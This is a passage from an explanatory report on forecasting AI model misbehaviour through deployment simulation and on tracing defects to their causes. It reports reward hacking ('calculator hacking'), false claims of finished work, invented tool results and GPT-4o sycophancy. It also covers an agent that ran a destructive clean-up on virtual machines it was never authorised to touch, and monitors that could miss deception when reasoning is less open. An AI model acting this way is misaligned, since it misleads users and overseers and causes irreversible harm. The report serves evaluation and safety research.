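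Much of that gap comes from extremism. No model produced any extremist content on the challenging prompts, so those tests predicted no change in all three releases and were wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so the results for all 27 comparisons, large and small, also matter. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the challenging prompts in 16. Without extremism, they are almost equal, at 17 and 16 out of 24. The simulation's clearest advantage is that it can still detect changes after the older tests have become too easy.

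The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and actual rates, over 60 forecasts (20 categories in each of three releases). The typical error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

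A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others. Anyone who knew only that ChatGPT often states things it has reason to doubt and rarely praises extremists would also achieve a high correlation. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the published rates, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

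### Why the old rate was hard to beat

The simplest forecast is that the new version will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but their results did not support that. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The predictions made before the release were also more accurate in 11 categories, and the improved predictions were more accurate in 12 before the team corrected an error in its data.

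The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
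| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The old rate did well partly because many rates changed little. Nine of the 20 changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for these the simulation mostly added error and was closer than the old rate in only three. It was closer in eight of the 11 that changed more. The comparison on those 11 is somewhat biased against the old rate, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

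The average also depends on very few categories, because the scoring method gives most weight to large absolute errors, which occur mainly in common categories. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on tool results. These differences nearly cancel, so calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's overall deficit. The study therefore can't show which method is better in general.

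The result does suggest considerable continuity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rate at which ChatGPT falsely claimed to have finished a task in January almost exactly predicted the rate in March. This supports OpenAI's argument that developers can learn about the next system from the current one, at least for two versions a few months apart in the same product. But a forecast that assumed no change would have missed that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. Many negative flips, where the new model fails at something the old one got right, can also occur even if the overall rate is steady.

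For the typical category, rates varied more within one version's deployment than between one version and the next, although the largest changes came with new versions. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of the variation within a version. A complaint about ChatGPT can therefore go out of date before OpenAI replaces the model. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of those from a longer period.

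### The calculator hacking miss

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352 per million, 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 110 per million, also too low but much closer.

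An error like this can come from differences between GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.2's, or from differences between the simulated environment, including its tools and the software that runs the model, and ChatGPT's. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the conversations now matched, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates came from the environment. The gap between this simulation and the original forecast came from the difference in conversations.

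The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the change in conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this.

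This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask, but less encouraging for the hospital. OpenAI had the right model and its own users' conversations, yet a mismatch in the surrounding system ruined the forecast for a defect that depends on a tool. Even an accurate ChatGPT forecast could therefore be badly wrong in the hospital's system for any defect that involves tools or retrieved documents.

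The simulation was better at showing that calculator hacking existed than at predicting its rate. When the researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated search for new misbehaviour found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing GPT-5.1. But the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so finding it is little evidence of how well the search would find rarer problems.

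OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It found no calculator hacking, though the earlier miss makes that only weakly reassuring. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation. At that point, publicly checked ChatGPT forecasts still covered only three releases.

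### Replaying old public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of their three newer models. Using WildChat also tests how much accuracy a forecast loses when the inputs come from another site and are two or three years old.

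Using WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations reduced the forecasts' accuracy less than one might expect, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In comparisons of two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between rates on WildChat and rates in real use was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original conversations were with models that did not have the defect.

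Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll considered these six the most relevant to agents, and they include fabricated facts, invented tool results and false claims of finished work. A few extreme errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference, because the average error over all eight misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat is a poor source of data on such defects. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

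Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts through the APIs of 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models with scores on both tests, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chat may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves in serious situations. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Either way, an organisation choosing between suppliers could use public conversations to draw up a shortlist, though it might want a judge that none of those suppliers made.

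### Coding agents with simulated tools

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). It also left out conversations with file attachments and those of users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore contained no traffic from systems like the hospital's.

In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 Codex sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the files and services it used may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the response to each tool call.

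They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original session, including its tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This is a strong result, but the team had spent eight rounds tuning both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

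A convincing simulation can still produce inaccurate rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI describes the resulting misalignment rates as "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that nearly all of this misalignment was minor, such as acting when the user had only asked a question, or treating existing work as its own. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the rate of level-3 behaviour was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

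More worryingly, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of actual internal use showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. The match between forecast and monitoring is the best available evidence that replay works for agents. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rest only on sessions with the older model.

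OpenAI treats these results as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety outside it, because outside users do different work. Its engineers also often run the model at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects makes it more persistent and more likely to overstep. System prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect, so a customer whose prompt tells an agent never to give up could see more overstepping than one whose prompt tells it to stop and ask.

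### Replaying an organisation's own traffic

An integrated deployer can avoid the difference in users by replaying its own traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated sessions takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. A forecast about ChatGPT would not have revealed the second fault, which was in the serving stack.

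In Nubank's simulation, tools that could change something return invented responses in the right format, so the tests do not cover what happens in the bank's other systems, how long those systems take to respond or whether an action has side effects. The bank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

The hospital's summaries are easier to replay because each one starts from a doctor's note and there is no user to simulate. Replaying a random sample of last month's notes would let the hospital estimate the defect rate, which it cannot do with the test notes it wrote for special cases.

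### Rare failures and new abilities

Replay can only find behaviour that occurs in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. For GPT-5.4, it found none in about 700,000 real conversations. If the search catches every kind that appears at least ten times, this result rules out only kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies.

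This floor matters less for a small deployer than for OpenAI. A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year would see a one-in-200,000 defect about once every four years. Whether it can accept that depends on how much harm a single case could do. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate, but they have not yet built this into the method.

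Detection also depends on OpenAI's graders, which look for deceptive behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. That reasoning sometimes includes an explicit statement that a claim is false. If future models reason less openly, the measured rates could fall both in the simulation and in the check after release, even if behaviour doesn't improve. The forecast would then look accurate although both rates were too low.

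New abilities are a harder problem, because users change their requests when a new version can do more, and old conversations include few of the new requests. Williams and colleagues caution that their results, all from one series of models, do not show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The hospital will make such a jump if it goes straight from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna. If it also lets the new model update medication lists for the first time, it will have no earlier sessions of that task to replay.

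## Case reports of defects traced to their cause

Audits and forecasts can estimate how often a defect occurs, but they rarely identify the component that caused it. After a real failure, the company running the system can search its code and logs for the cause, and sometimes it publishes what it finds. Other organisations can then check whether their own systems use the faulty component.

### One scaffold in three products

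In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after more complaints.

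The second change affected how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March, to save money and time, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost more of its reasoning, it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

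On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (an agent for office tasks) and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's scaffold. They did not affect the API, so a company that called the same model through the API from its own scaffold avoided the defects, but one that built its agent with the SDK may have had them. Anthropic does not say which changes reached which product, so an SDK developer cannot tell whether all three applied. Many businesses also encountered the defects in Claude Code itself, which is popular with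 enterprise engineering teams, according to Fortune (2026).

Because the defects were in the scaffold, they also affected more than one model. The first two changes affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The third, a new instruction, affected those two and Opus 4.7, which came out the same day. Anyone who upgraded to Opus 4.7 to escape the problem would have got the instruction as well.

API customers can still learn from these faults, because they could cause similar ones themselves. A hospital that wants short summaries might well put a strict word limit in its prompt, and the Claude Code case is a reason to test that limit first. The case is weak evidence that the limit would do harm, since the drop was small, concerned coding and depended partly on other prompt changes. The deletion bug involved an ordinary API option for clearing old reasoning, so a customer who set that option wrongly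 could also have an agent that loses its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug, which had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact build customers use.

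OpenAI made a similar mistake with a ChatGPT setting. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a change on 10 January 2026 accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at its "Extended" level, and OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February. During those 25 days, a user could easily have mistaken the shorter thinking for a change in the model itself.

### The same model on three platforms

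Anthropic sells Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August and September 2025, three faults in the serving stack made Claude's answers worse, but customers' chances of encountering them varied widely by platform. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the causes and rates.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock, and the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

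At those rates, a customer sending 1,000 requests on the worst day would have had about 160 misrouted on Anthropic's own service and about two on Bedrock. A Vertex customer would probably have had none, because the rate there was below one in 250,000. Some misrouted requests may still have received good answers.

The misrouted requests were also clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. A customer who tried Claude in a few sessions could have concluded either that it was fine or that it was badly broken.

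The other two faults began around 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the shortcut could drop the most probable token. Neither fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

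The fault in the shortcut existed before its symptoms appeared. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, a few lines of code that also kept this deeper fault from showing in Claude's responses, though nobody knew it. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the fault.

Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing fault and 8 days to fix the stray characters. It fixed the faulty shortcut after about 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3. Its benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

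Users noticed the problem early, but their reports did little to help identify the cause. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

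Pinning a version would not have protected anyone from these faults, because the weights never changed. Providers also change the serving stack under pinned versions in normal operation. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 3 February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that some results might improve. A repair can also change behaviour that a deployer has tuned for. After replacing the faulty shortcut, Anthropic suggested that some customers might want to readjust top-p, a setting that limits which tokens the model can choose from.

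### Which versions of GPT-4o became sycophantic

The hospital's first concern was a version of GPT-4o that agrees with users too readily. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training.

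The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This assessment is early, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects.

Before the release, a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but results on the standard tests were good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

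Whether API customers also received the April update depended on the model name they used. OpenAI offered pinned versions of every model except chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that followed ChatGPT. In spring 2025 the plain name gpt-4o pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, according to a post that appears to come from OpenAI staff in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. So customers who used the plain name or a dated snapshot should not have received the update. The hospital's snapshot was more than eight months older than the update.

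It is less certain whether the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest received the update. On the day OpenAI completed the rollout, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers could not yet use the new version through the API. A day later, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Both could be right if OpenAI updated the alias between the two reports. The Decoder may also have been describing how the alias normally worked.

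OpenAI's own records do not show whether the April update reached the API. OpenAI did not mention the API in its release notes for 25 and 29 April, although it had said in the notes for the previous update, on 27 March, that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest received that update. The API changelog has no entry for the April update or the rollback, but it also has none for the March update, an omission Willison (2025) pointed out at the time. The lack of an April entry is therefore not evidence that the API was unaffected.

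If the alias did receive the update, the problem may have been worse for its customers than for ChatGPT users from Sunday night onward. OpenAI's quick fix was a change to ChatGPT's system prompt, which did not reach API customers, so they would have had to wait for the rollback or find their own fix.

Customers with dated snapshots also benefited from a delay. In March, OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks, but the last dated GPT-4o snapshot was still the one from November 2024. If OpenAI had based a new snapshot on the April version before noticing the fault, customers could have pinned a version that contained the defect.

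The hospital can rule out the April update as a cause of wrong doses in its summaries, but it still has to test for these errors because earlier versions of GPT-4o could also be sycophantic.

### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update restored old instructions that changed how the @grok account interpreted people's posts, and these were live for 16 hours.

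Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the update led Grok to draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones. xAI froze the public account's replies on Tuesday evening but left private chats with Grok available. If xAI's explanation is complete, the fault was in the software and instructions around that account, and it would not have affected a business using the Grok API with its own instructions.

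Musk's comments suggest that explanation is incomplete. On 9 July he described Grok as too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, 2025). The old instructions may have triggered a tendency already in the weights, in which case other products built on those weights could have had the same tendency without those instructions.

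On 14 July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to the defence secretary to question the award to xAI, citing Grok's offensive posts among her concerns. The distinction matters here because a military system with no connection to X would not include the @grok account's code but might well use the same weights. The department could test whether the weights contributed to the posts by running its intended model with and without the old instructions and comparing the answers.

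The Grok case gives some support to the claim that public use provides early warning. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes xAI thanking X's millions of users for helping it identify the problem quickly. But Grok's replies were public and shocking. If an internal government tool started giving slightly slanted summaries, far fewer people would see them and the fault would be much harder to recognise.

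### A fault that ordinary users could not find

Some faults occur only in software that organisations add themselves, such as LiteLLM, a proxy that passes their requests on to different AI providers. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM broke prompt caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its work on text it has already processed, which makes long sessions cheaper.

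*Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM that lasted from 4 July until LiteLLM released a corrected version on 10 July. For customers who reported the fault, answers were still correct, but the share of requests that could reuse cached text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled.

Individual subscribers who used Claude Code without the proxy could not have encountered this fault, so nobody could have learned of it from their experience. They had seen a similar symptom in the spring, though, when some reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic believes its deletion bug also disrupted caching, which would explain this. An organisation whose bills jumped in July could easily have suspected the old Claude Code bug when the cause was in its own proxy.

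### Cause and spread

The table compares the faults by which part failed and which deployments had that part. The times run from the start of a fault to its correction in the affected product, because few accounts state how long diagnosis alone took.

| Fault | Part that failed | Deployments that had it | Deployments that did not | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower effort | Scaffold setting | Claude Code, Agent SDK and Cowork, for the three Claude Code faults together | Anthropic's API | 34 days |
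| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Scaffold | As above | Anthropic's API | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | System prompt | As above | Anthropic's API | 4 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving stack | Anthropic's own services, and far less often Bedrock and Vertex AI | None of the three platforms escaped entirely | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | Serving stack | Anthropic's own services | Bedrock, Vertex AI | 8 days |
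| Claude: dropped tokens | Serving stack | Anthropic's own services | Bedrock, Vertex AI | About 10 to 18 days |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Post-training | ChatGPT, possibly chatgpt-4o-latest | Pinned snapshots | About 5 days |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | Instructions and code, perhaps also weights | The @grok account on X | Not established | 16 hours |
| LiteLLM: broken caching | Customer's proxy | Claude Code through LiteLLM and Bedrock | Claude Code without the proxy | 6 days |

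In most of these cases, the model's name did not reliably indicate who had the fault. Sonnet 4 customers had very different experiences depending on their platform, while the word limits affected three models in one scaffold. A deployer reading about a fault should therefore find out which part failed before checking whether it uses the same model. Calculator hacking is a harder case because it involved both a model's tendency and a particular tool, so a deployer would have to check for both.

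A serving-stack fault can also be too rare for a small regular test to catch. Suppose a hospital using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API had run 200 test notes every week. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have sent an average of 1.6 notes per test to the wrong server, and both the old and new outputs might have looked acceptable. At the 16% peak, it would have misrouted an average of 32 notes. On Bedrock, even at its peak rate there, the fault would have misrouted only about one note in every three weekly tests.

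The small drop from the word limits would also have been hard to detect. If a model normally gets 80% of 200 cases right, chance alone moves the score by almost three percentage points in a typical run. Repeated tests on the same notes would help, but a weekly check is better at finding large failures than slight declines.

Scaffolds supplied by AI companies could make shared faults more common in medicine. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that combine some of its models with a scaffold for clinical questions. When these configurations search the web, they use a dedicated index of medical sources. If the hospital switched to one, it could share faults with every other customer using the same scaffold or index. Reports from those customers would then be more useful to it than complaints about ordinary ChatGPT.

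### Gaps in the public record

These cases are not a representative sample. Companies decide which faults to explain, and they have more reason to explain a fault when many people have complained about it. A fault that nobody noticed, or that affected one large customer under a confidentiality agreement, is unlikely to get a postmortem. The table therefore cannot show what share of defects comes from scaffolds, serving stacks or weights.

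These case reports probably also overstate how often consumers are the first to notice a defect. Businesses and hospitals seldom publish their internal failures, and the LiteLLM figures cover only customers who came forward. Automated monitoring can also find faults before anyone complains publicly. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because its monitoring had detected more flagged content.

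Providers' incident records often leave out information that other deployers need. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status record for the serving-stack faults, lists the affected models and dates, but the only affected services it names are Anthropic's own. The routing fault also affected Bedrock and Vertex AI, and customers of those services who relied on the record would have had no sign of this.

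Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), a shorter record, names the model and three affected services (the Claude app, the API and Claude Code). It covers about 70 minutes on 10 January but gives no cause. A shared component is a reasonable guess because all three services were affected, but a deployer could not tell from the record whether the same fault was possible on another platform.

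Public collections of AI incidents have a related weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news reports, which often name only the product. A report that "ChatGPT" gave dangerous advice does not identify the model snapshot, the system prompt or the tools. If nobody recorded those details at the time, they cannot be added to the database later.

An organisation can at least keep better records of its own. The hospital could store the snapshot, prompt version, scaffold version, platform and time with each summary. If its provider later published the dates of a fault, staff could find the summaries written during that period and recheck them, starting with those that mention doses.
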